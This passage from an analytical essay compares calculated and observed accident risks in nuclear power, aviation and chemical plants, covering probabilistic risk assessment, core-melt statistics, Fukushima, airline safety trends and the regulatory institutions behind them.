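The last example fails because Perrow treated petrochemical plants as complex and tightly coupled and gave them their own chapter. The record of nuclear weapons is also weaker evidence against his theory than it looks. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 in 100 each year, the world would have a 55 percent chance of going sixty years without one. Only a yearly chance of about 1 in 20 or more is hard to reconcile with the record. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, instead used near misses with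 these weapons to test the two schools, though Leveson and her colleagues observe that readers can take his cases as proof of either luck or good defences. Airliners are harder for Perrow to explain, because they make millions of flights a year and crashes have become much rarer without aircraft becoming any simpler.

If Perrow means by "inevitable" only that the chance of an accident is above zero, no safety record could contradict him. But he would then be saying very little, since ordinary workplaces also have some chance of an accident.

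A stronger, testable version of his claim is that among systems with similar hazards, the complex and tightly coupled ones have more system accidents for the same amount of activity. To test it, researchers would have to score individual designs for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might instead have inferred an industry's place on the chart from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. He wrote that the scheme needed testing on systems he had not examined.

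Researchers would also need a firmer definition of a system accident. Perrow's definition requires failures to interact in a way that nobody anticipated, but hindsight changes what people think they could have anticipated. After the incident at Davis-Besse, a few engineers knew that a stuck relief valve and a misleading gauge could occur together, but the combination still surprised the operators at Three Mile Island. Two researchers who agreed on all the facts could classify the Three Mile Island accident differently, one as a failure to pass on a warning and the other as a system accident.

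Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies does not depend on whether accidents are inevitable. An accident that is certain to happen eventually may be tolerable if it happens once in a million years, but may be intolerable if it happens once in thirty, even if good management could in principle prevent it. A government following the advice needs to know how often the accident will happen and how many people it will kill, and Perrow's chart gives neither number.

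## Calculated accident risks compared with what happened

Perrow's chart doesn't give accident frequencies. Engineers try to calculate them with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the failure rates of parts and the ways their failures combine. Meltdowns are too rare to average, but pumps, valves and switches fail often enough to count. Many nuclear engineers call the method probabilistic safety analysis.

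### How the calculation works

An analyst begins with an initiating event, which is anything that disrupts normal operation. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Its cooling pumps then need power from another source.

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each barrier according to whether it works. Here the tree branches on whether either of two emergency diesel generators starts, and then on whether engineers restore outside power before the core overheats. The path on which every barrier fails ends in a melted core.

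The probability at each branch comes from a fault tree. The analyst starts from a failure, such as "no diesel power", and works backwards to everything that could produce it. A flat battery or a closed fuel valve could each stop a generator, so the analyst adds those probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. The pumps lose power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities for the two generators. If each fails to start 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If engineers also fail to restore the supply in time on 1 occasion in 10, the yearly frequency of the whole sequence is

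0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000005

or once in 2 million years. The sum of all such sequences, over all initiating events, is the core damage frequency.

But the generators may not fail independently. Suppose that 10 percent of each one's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flooded basement. Both generators then fail from a shared cause 1 time in 1,000, and from separate causes at the same moment about 1 time in 12,000 (0.009 × 0.009). Together that makes about 1 in 900, which raises the calculated frequency of a melt from once in 2 million years to once in 185,000.

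A third generator of the same kind hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of all the generators failing from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With the shared cause, it reduces that chance only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. The result depends mostly on the 10 percent figure, for which analysts have little data because good equipment rarely fails all at once.

Real assessments are very large. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe the one for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, where one of them works. It covers more than 200 initiating events, including a solar storm, and has 4,260 fault trees, 350 groups of parts that could fail from a common cause and over 10,000 pages of documentation. They complain that only highly specialized experts can even try to understand such models, and point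 out that nobody can prove that the list of accident sequences is complete.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to the rule book

The first full assessment of this kind was American. In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT (not the Jens Rasmussen who wrote about drift), proposed adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, his contact at the Atomic Energy Commission was persuaded but wondered whether they dared try it yet. The commission promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

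The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the final report in October 1975. The report, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300.

The executive summary caused most of the trouble. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, it claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that the study had probably underestimated both the likelihood of accidents and their consequences. After Congressman Morris Udall also raised misgivings, the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis. In January 1979 the commission disowned the executive summary, a step that NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) calls a public humiliation.

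The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later and revived interest in the method. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important routes to a meltdown, and the accident involved both.

Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group wanted regulators to use the method much more, to direct their effort towards the places where plants were really weak. The utilities' research body, EPRI, went further and defended WASH-1400's numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four.

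The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calls probabilistic risk assessment one of its "most powerful tools" for writing rules. International guidelines ask for no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one per 100,000 at new ones. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that vendors claim much lower frequencies. Areva calculated one such accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse about one in 2 million for its AP1000, but the Princeton physicist M. V. Ramana considers these figures misleading.

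### Counting the melts

The world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting per year, we would expect about 0.2 melts in that time. The chance of three or more separate accidents would be

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. There have been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. So 1 in 100,000 cannot be anywhere near the average over the industry's history.

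But regulators set that figure for new plants, and most of the experience comes from old ones. At 1 in 10,000, the limit for old plants, we would expect about two accidents in the world's experience so far, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. WASH-1400's central estimate is between these two figures. At that rate, we would expect one accident, with about a 9 percent chance of three or more.

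WASH-1400 was about American reactors, though, which had accumulated only about 860 reactor-years by the end of 1979. Its central estimate implies a roughly 4 percent chance of at least one core melt by then, but ending the count just after an accident biases the comparison against the study. Over the 4,300 American reactor-years that Wheatley and Kröger's group counted up to 2018, the chance rises to 19 percent, high enough that a melt would be unremarkable.

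The answer also depends on what we count as a melt. Every row of the table uses the IAEA total. The last two rows come from Thomas Cochran's 2011 list of partial melts, which includes two American experimental reactors.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 10,300 |
| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 6,900 |
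| Reactors that melted in those three accidents | 5 | 4,100 |
| Cochran's list, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 2,100 |
| Cochran's list, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 1,700 |

Fukushima can be counted as three accidents or as one, depending on the purpose. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so all three reactors that melted down should count toward the average. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are one piece of evidence about how often such accidents happen. Treating them as three independent accidents leads to far too much confidence in the result.

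Others have made simpler mistakes that overstate the risk. Two months after Fukushima, an engineer and an economist wrote in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They had divided four exploded reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result, about 1.2, is the expected number of accidents, not a probability. Even if their accident rate is right, the probability of at least one accident in that period is about 70 percent.

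### Ten accidents, four answers

In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) fitted four statistical models to the ten accidents on Cochran's list.

Two models assumed that reactors had been equally safe since the 1950s. These gave a rate of around 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, and Fukushima raised it by only 8 percent. A third let the rate fall steadily over time, and it found a significant improvement. On that model Fukushima more than tripled the rate, but only to about 1 in 31,000. The last model gave old accidents less weight than recent ones, so that an accident ten years ago counts for about 13 percent of one today. Fukushima then raised the rate about 44-fold, to 1 in 500. (The paper's abstract says tenfold, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

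The authors prefer the last model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the years were independent. Its estimate of 1 in 500 implies a meltdown somewhere in the world about every 14 months, though no power reactor has melted down since. This doesn't refute the model, because its estimate falls after each year without a meltdown, but a method whose estimate changes so much after one event is a poor guide to long-run risk. The steadier models are no better founded, because they assume that a reactor in 2010 was as dangerous as one in 1960, which is hard to believe.

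Because few reactor cores have melted, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied a wider set of nuclear accidents and measured them by cost. They collected 174 accidents that had killed somebody or done at least $50,000 of damage, and concentrated on those that had cost more than $20 million. The rate of these costlier accidents had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, to between 2 and 3 a year per thousand reactors.

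After 1980 the median loss from an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but very large losses became more common relative to the rest. An accident that cost ten times as much was only about three and a half times as rare. Fukushima accounted for almost 60 percent of all the damage since 1946. The researchers calculated from these losses that there was a 50 percent chance of another loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, but acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty". They suggest that better safety systems may prevent small accidents but lead to occasional huge ones. They also think that operators reported more of the small accidents after Three Mile Island, which alone would lower the median.

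Specialists in probabilistic risk assessment reply that their figures do not contradict the accident record, because most assessments cover only a plant's normal operation, or only failures that begin inside it, while the record counts accidents from every cause. Other nuclear experts object to pooling data from different reactors, since designs vary and the industry modifies reactors after each accident. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette answer that insurers face the same problem when clients learn from their mistakes, yet still find stable patterns.

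Three years later, Wheatley and Sornette, with two reactor-safety engineers, reached a more favorable result by counting precursors, which are events that would have damaged a core if more had gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each event would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities, and divide by the number of reactor-years. The American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and has averaged roughly 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year since 1980. Wheatley, Sornette and their colleagues accept that current American PRA figures below 1 in 10,000 are about right.

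This is the best evidence that the calculations have become realistic, but it is partly circular, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each precursor came. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

Researchers still disagree about how well calculated risks match experience. Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, replaced generic failure rates with records of severe power cuts at nuclear plants and elsewhere, and got a chance of core damage 2 to 200 times higher than in recent licensing submissions. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, show that 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years on average at a rate typical of past events, but every 2,500 years at a rate typical of probabilistic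 risk assessment (PRA).

The record since 1990 is consistent with a core-melt accident rate of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. There has been one such accident in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At the higher rate, we would expect one or two over that period, while at the lower rate the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent.

### The hazard that the calculation left out

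On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the emergency diesel generators started. Then a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of them, along with pumps and electrical equipment. The cores of three reactors overheated and melted. The neighbouring Daini plant also flooded, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept the cores cool.

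Errors in the failure rate of diesel generators could not explain this. Even with the exact rate, an analyst would have been multiplying small probabilities for barriers that a single wave could disable together. Suppose such a wave arrives once in 1,000 years and always causes a core melt. If all the other sequences add up to 1 in 100,000 per year, a calculation that omits the wave gives a total about a hundred times too low, however carefully the analyst worked on the rest.

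Waves above 10 metres had hit the area before, but researchers documented them only in the 1980s, after the plant was built. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say that the operator, TEPCO, and the regulator then ignored this evidence. Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, therefore reject TEPCO's view that the accident was a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. They reserve the term for things unknown to science, which excludes things that somebody else knew and scenarios that analysts knew about but dropped because the probability fell below a cut-off. Some of this is easy to say in hindsight, as it was with the warnings before Three Mile Island, but a record of past waves on the same coast is much more specific than the usual warnings.

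The problem also occurs outside the nuclear industry. In 2002 a flood at a Czech chemical plant lifted chlorine tanks, tore off a safety valve and released over 80 tonnes of chlorine. The plant had prepared for a 100-year flood, but the water rose 1.3 metres above that level. Historical records showed that similar floods had happened there before. Preparing for a 100-year flood also gives limited protection, since a plant that runs for 30 years has a 26 percent chance of a worse one.

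Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, attribute 95 percent of the operational risk in their precursor data to factors originating outside the plant. If that figure is even roughly right, the specialists who defend PRA are also admitting a serious limitation in it. An assessment that covers only internal failures may be sound, but it leaves out most of the risk, and its result shouldn't be presented to the public as the chance of a meltdown.

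### What a clean record can prove

New designs have no accidents to count, which their makers present as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A record of n trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

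To support a claim that the risk of a core melt is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, operators would need 300,000 reactor-years without one. The 415 reactors now running would take more than 700 years to accumulate that many, and their design would have to stay largely unchanged throughout. Supporting the claim for the EPR would take nearly 5 million reactor-years without a melt.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing can support a moderate claim about software reliability but not an extreme one. The target for the most critical systems in an airliner was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They also showed that, with almost no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has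 only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For an extreme claim, engineers have to rely on arguments about the design and on how well similar systems have done.

That doesn't mean the software is unreliable. In a mailing-list discussion, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin pointed to the "manifest success" of critical avionics. Lock (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that such equipment may be reliable in itself and still fail as part of a system that includes people, citing Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Both can be right without contradicting Littlewood and Strigini, whose argument is about what anyone can know before the aircraft enters service. Avionics makers have since had decades of flying in which to learn how reliable their equipment is.

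### Why airliners are different

John Downer, who studies the sociology of technological failure, builds on this difference in *Rational Accidents* (2024) to make a general argument that tests and models can never establish the near-perfect reliability we demand of reactors and similar technologies. Every test differs from real service, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Some of those judgements will be wrong even when everyone has been careful. In an earlier paper, *Anatomy of a disaster*, he called the resulting failures epistemic accidents. His example was the Aloha Airlines jet whose fuselage tore open in flight in 1988.

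Yet airliners have achieved this kind of reliability. Downer attributes this to experience rather than calculation. Manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew them in huge numbers, and investigators learned from many crashes. By the 3/n rule, 30 million flights without a crash would support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the world's airlines make at least that many flights in a year. Reactor operators gain only about 415 reactor-years of experience in the same time, from a more varied fleet, and society could not tolerate the number of meltdowns needed to learn the same way.

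The nuclear side replies that reactors vary less than Downer's argument requires. Wheatley and colleagues observe that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers, and that every major accident had a precursor somewhere. Engineers can also learn from precursors much of what they would learn from an accident. This is a good reply when the claimed risk is 1 in 10,000, because hundreds of precursors provide a lot of information about risks of that size. It is much weaker when the claim is 1 in a million, because the danger then probably lies in something that has not yet produced a precursor, or whose precursors nobody has recognized.

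It also takes effort to keep a reliable design reliable. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight because the factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it. Nobody died, but Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that somebody probably would have if the seats beside the hole had been occupied.

### What the numbers are good for

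The total risk estimate is the least reliable output of a PRA, but it is the one people outside the industry most want. Under the ALARP test, a tenfold change in an accident's frequency can reverse the decision to buy a safety system, and estimates for reactors differ by more than a factor of ten. Wheatley and colleagues, who are not hostile to PRA, think it is mainly useful for comparing options within a plant. They say governments and companies rely on the absolute figures because they have nothing better.

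A risk calculation can still rank options correctly when its total is badly wrong. For example, the owner of the two diesel generators might be able to afford either to add a third one beside them or to move one of the pair to higher ground with its own fuel. The third generator leaves the chance of losing all diesel power at about 1 in 1,000. If the move cuts the share of failures that have a common cause from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. The move is still the better choice if the generators fail three times as often as the analyst assumed. The third generator looks better only if the analyst leaves out common causes altogether.

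Plants have made large changes of this kind. The owners of the Beznau plant in Switzerland spent half a billion dollars on safety systems in protected bunkers, and the plant's calculated core damage frequency dropped sharply around 1990. Because that frequency is calculated, the drop doesn't measure how much safer the plant became, but a bunker is a sensible protection against a single event that could disable everything outside it.

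*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* surveyed five sectors, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that regulators in all of them combine calculated risks with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet however unlikely the danger seems. Since Fukushima, designers have been working on reactors that can cool themselves for long periods without mains or generator power. Such a reactor would have a better chance of surviving a tsunami, or a fire or flood that the risk analysis had left out.

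## Long-run accident records in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

Another way to judge a risk management regime is to check whether deaths from the hazard have fallen over several decades. Airlines have the best statistics on this and the chemical industry has the worst, which makes the chemical industry's safety record hard to assess.

### Fifty years of flying

Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, measures the chance that a passenger who boards an airliner will die on that trip, whether from an accident or an attack. He and Jan Reig Torra updated the figures in 2024, and MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists them:

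| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Barnett measures the risk of flying in deaths per boarding, and this risk has roughly halved every decade. The measure makes the result more convincing because crashes happen mostly around take-off and landing. If airlines simply flew longer routes, deaths per kilometre would fall but deaths per boarding would not.

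The world average combines countries with very different levels of risk. In the two safest groups of countries, which include the United States, China, India and most of Europe, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was about 1 in 2 million, which is 36.5 times the risk in the safest group and worse than the world average twenty years earlier.

The years since 2022 are harder to interpret. The trade publication FlightGlobal calls 2023 the safest year in airline history. In December 2024, a Jeju Air jet overran a runway in South Korea and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67. In June 2025, an Air India jet crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260, including 19 people on the ground. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Ahmedabad crash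 accounted for 67 percent of airline deaths in 2025.

Even the direction of the trend depends on whose count is used. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, reported 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, and presented the fall as a significant achievement. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, while IATA's also include charters. ICAO's drop is also weak evidence that flying became safer, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18 percent of the time if flying had been equally dangerous in both years.

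The death rate also depends on which years are included. ICAO (2025) recorded 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024, and there were 387 in 2025. Across 2024 and 2025, there was about one death for every 14 million passengers, no better than in 2018–2022. Including 2023, which was unusually safe, improves the rate to about one in 18 million, almost exactly what it would be if it had halved every decade.

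IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) describes a significant long-term reduction in accidents of all kinds, from 1.61 per million flights in 2016 to 1.32 in 2025. But the rate was 1.06 in 2017, so it rose by a quarter between that year and 2025. Five-year averages are more reliable. IATA also calculates a "fatality risk", in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half an accident. The five-year average of this risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was 0.12 again in 2025.

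The long decline is real, but it may have stalled since about 2019. One bias in IATA's accident count makes the industry's recent record look worse. IATA counts an event as an accident if it causes more than $1 million in damage, and it hasn't raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder accidents than it used to.

No airliner crash in the first nine months of 2026 was on the scale of Ahmedabad, but a very bad one nearly happened on 30 September, when a co-pilot with an axe attacked the captain of a FlyDubai flight bound for Israel. The wounded captain opened the cockpit door, passengers overpowered the attacker, and the plane landed in Saudi Arabia. Lidman, Madhani and Magdy (2026), in *What's known about the FlyDubai attack probe and the red flags*, report that investigators are treating the attack as planned terrorism and want to know why a man previously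 flagged for extremist views was flying the route. The apparent failure to vet him was as serious as if the plane had crashed, but the year's death toll doesn't reflect it.

### How airlines learn from accidents

Barnett and Reig Torra measured the decline but did not test its causes. Barnett suggests a mixture of better technology, extensive training and rigorous work by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates crashes. These are connected by a routine for finding out what went wrong and applying the lesson to every similar aircraft.

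Aviation's response to an accident starts with an investigation meant to prevent the next one, not to assign blame. An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires states to investigate and report. Investigators who don't write the safety rules can criticize the people who do, while a regulator investigating itself might avoid such criticism.

Confidential reporting lets the aviation industry learn from mistakes before they cause a fatal accident. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a system through which crews could report such mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots would have little reason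 to report their own errors to an agency that could use the reports to punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

Once the regulator knows the remedy, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that applies to every aircraft of a type. The day after the door panel blew out of the Boeing jet in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. Few other industries can do this. Each oil refinery, for example, is usually built to its own design, so an engineer who finds a fault in one cannot simply order the same repair at the others.

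IATA found that states had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. African states completed 19 percent and had the highest accident rate. The countries of the former Soviet Union completed the most, 81 percent, but had the second-highest accident rate, so completing reports is not enough to make flying safe.

Officials also fail to act on warnings. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found 85 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the same airport had come within 1,500 feet (460 metres) horizontally and 200 feet (60 metres) vertically. The data had been available before the crash, but officials hadn't acted on the pattern. ICAO audits national regulators and gives them an average score of 69 percent. One of the main weaknesses it finds is in resolving safety problems the regulators have already identified.

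### American reactors since 1979

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to plot by decade, so operators track smaller events. A common measure is how often a reactor shuts down automatically because something has gone wrong. In the United States, this happened about seven times per reactor per year of operation in 1980 and less than once by the late 1990s. Over the same period, the average plant's output rose from a little over half of its maximum to nearly 90 percent. The rate of accident precursors also fell after Three Mile Island.

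Much of the credit usually goes to INPO, the utilities' own inspectorate. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, interviews them and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO presents the grades to all the utilities' chief executives together, so those whose plants got poor grades have to face their peers.

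A poor grade from INPO can be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the mutual insurer that covers American nuclear plants against damage considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires the plants to belong to INPO. Utilities have a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because another meltdown might close them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

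INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the utility's directors that its management was to blame, and its two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked only after the regulator had legally forced the plant to close.

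INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which imposed many new requirements after 1979. Operators would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway, because an idle reactor loses a great deal of money. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes plant staff franker but prevents outsiders from checking whether a good grade predicts a safe plant.

The shutdown count can also miss the most dangerous problems, such as a corroding reactor lid, which doesn't cause a shutdown until it fails. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The plant had scored well on the NRC's performance indicators.

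### Chernobyl's toll

Outside the United States, the 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl accounts for most of the deaths attributed to nuclear accidents, and estimates of its death toll range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), by the UCLA environmental lawyer Edward Parson, gives about 35 early deaths from injuries and acute radiation, and about 4,000 eventual deaths from cancer, which it takes from a United Nations forum. The 4,000 figure covers only the 600,000 or so people who received the highest doses, mainly clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas, but Parson applies it to roughly five million people. In 2006 the World Health Organization put the total for that wider group at up to 9,000.

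Nobody can identify most of these deaths individually, because the cancers look like any others. Researchers estimate them by multiplying the population's total dose by a standard risk, usually about 5 deaths per 100 sieverts. If 100 million people each receive one thousandth of a sievert, which is less than half of what an average person gets from natural sources in a year, the total is 100,000 sieverts and the formula predicts 5,000 deaths. But the true number is zero if doses that small are harmless. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether researchers count tiny doses to very large populations. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner counted them and estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide.

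These disagreements matter less when nuclear power is compared with coal. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. Four thousand deaths would be 0.04 per terawatt-hour, and 60,000 would be 0.6. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010, which works out at about 7 per terawatt-hour.

To illustrate this, he writes that if Americans replaced all their coal plants with Chernobyl-type Soviet reactors, they could have three disasters like Chernobyl a year and still save thousands of lives. Assuming 4,000 deaths per disaster and the 2010 figure for coal deaths, they would save only about 1,000 lives. At 9,000 deaths per disaster, even two a year would be worse than coal. But even under Soviet management, reactors had a far better safety record than this.

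The comparison is a good argument for nuclear power over coal, but it is little evidence of how well nuclear regulation works. Coal kills mainly because burning it pollutes the air, and reactors don't burn anything, so a poorly managed reactor could still be safer than a well-managed coal plant.

The response to an accident can itself kill people. Parson writes that radiation deaths among the public at Fukushima were roughly zero and that the evacuation killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Japanese authorities have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among evacuees. The evacuation spared some people higher radiation doses, but hurriedly moving frail people out of hospitals and care homes evidently carried a large risk of its own.

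### Chemical plants and the missing denominator

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects accident reports under its Risk Management Program, which grew out of the law Congress passed after Bhopal. The program covers about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of listed dangerous substances. Each must report any release in the previous five years that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage.

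These sites had about 1,500 such accidents between 2004 and 2013, which killed about 60 people. The average fell from 150 accidents a year in that period to closer to 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. A drop of a third is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that chemical plants became a third safer to run.

Airline accidents can sensibly be measured per flight, but the EPA can measure chemical accidents only per site, which counts a refinery with dozens of hazardous processes the same as a waterworks with a few chlorine cylinders. Because the EPA doesn't know how many tonnes each site handled or how long each process ran, it cannot tell whether a fall in accidents came from safer work or from production moving abroad.

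The count can also make an improvement look like a failure. Some waterworks have replaced chlorine gas with bleach, which cannot drift across a town in a toxic cloud. A waterworks that no longer holds enough of a listed substance leaves the programme. The remaining sites are more dangerous on average, so accidents per site can rise even though the country has become safer.

Some of the worst accidents do not have to appear in the record because the chemical involved is not on the programme's list. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list in April 2013, when it exploded at a fertilizer store in West, Texas, and killed 15 people.

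The rules have changed repeatedly, which makes the trend even harder to interpret. The EPA tightened them in 2017 in response to the West explosion, reversed most of the changes in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. The 2024 version required some refineries and chemical plants to study safer alternatives to their processes, but in March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider that version. In its 2026 budget, the White House also proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, the small agency that investigates chemical accidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. The board cannot fine companies or make rules, so it has always depended on others to act on its findings.

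### Risks that people have managed well, and badly

Parson offers a theory of why some hazards are easier to manage than others. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to control it. By the time people know enough, many depend on it and resist control. Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that people have often escaped it, and he groups their successes into three types.

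The most common successes involve new technology that does harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators already understand the exhaust from a new engine. They usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catch up. Parson admits that this counts as success only if the damage is reversible.

Nuclear power and aviation belong to a second type, in which people cannot fully understand the risk but have built precaution into the equipment and the daily routine. They can do this because competent organizations run a limited number of facilities or very standardized machines, and because hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. He thinks the precautions may even be excessive, but considers that reasonable given people's ignorance of the risk.

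Parson's third type is the extreme risk from scientific research, such as early genetic engineering and particle colliders that a few experts feared could destroy the Earth. Governments fund most of this research, and the scientists know one another, so it is relatively easy to pause. The early experiments went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but he accepts that this might have been luck.

Some of the hard cases involve a way of causing harm that nobody had recognized, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. In others, the danger depends on how people behave, as when drivers use phones. Parson's last group is technologies so broad that people cannot agree what they are regulating. In 2016 he put synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in this group, and he mentions gene-editing kits that were already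 on sale to hobbyists for about $200.

The classification has the same weakness as Perrow's chart, because Parson knew how each case had turned out when he sorted them. But it fits the three industries reasonably well. Chemical plants usually fail in familiar ways, but there are far more of them than reactors, they vary enormously, and their owners have opposed regulation, so control is weaker than in aviation.

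Aviation also has trouble with the kinds of risk that Parson considers hard. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the door to lock out his captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. On the FlyDubai flight, the passengers could help only because the captain got the door open. Deliberate interference with satellite navigation is also growing quickly. IATA reports that cases of spoofing, in which somebody feeds an aircraft a false position, rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025.

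### What a falling trend can prove

Better technology, rather than risk management, could explain aviation's safety record. Modern engines rarely fail, and warning systems alert pilots when they are about to hit the ground or another aircraft. The two explanations overlap, since regulators made many of those systems compulsory, but comparing countries helps to separate them. Airlines everywhere buy jets from the same few manufacturers, yet the risk in the most dangerous group of countries is 36.5 times that in the safest. Older aircraft and poorer airports must explain some of the gap, but training, maintenance and oversight very likely explain a good deal of it.

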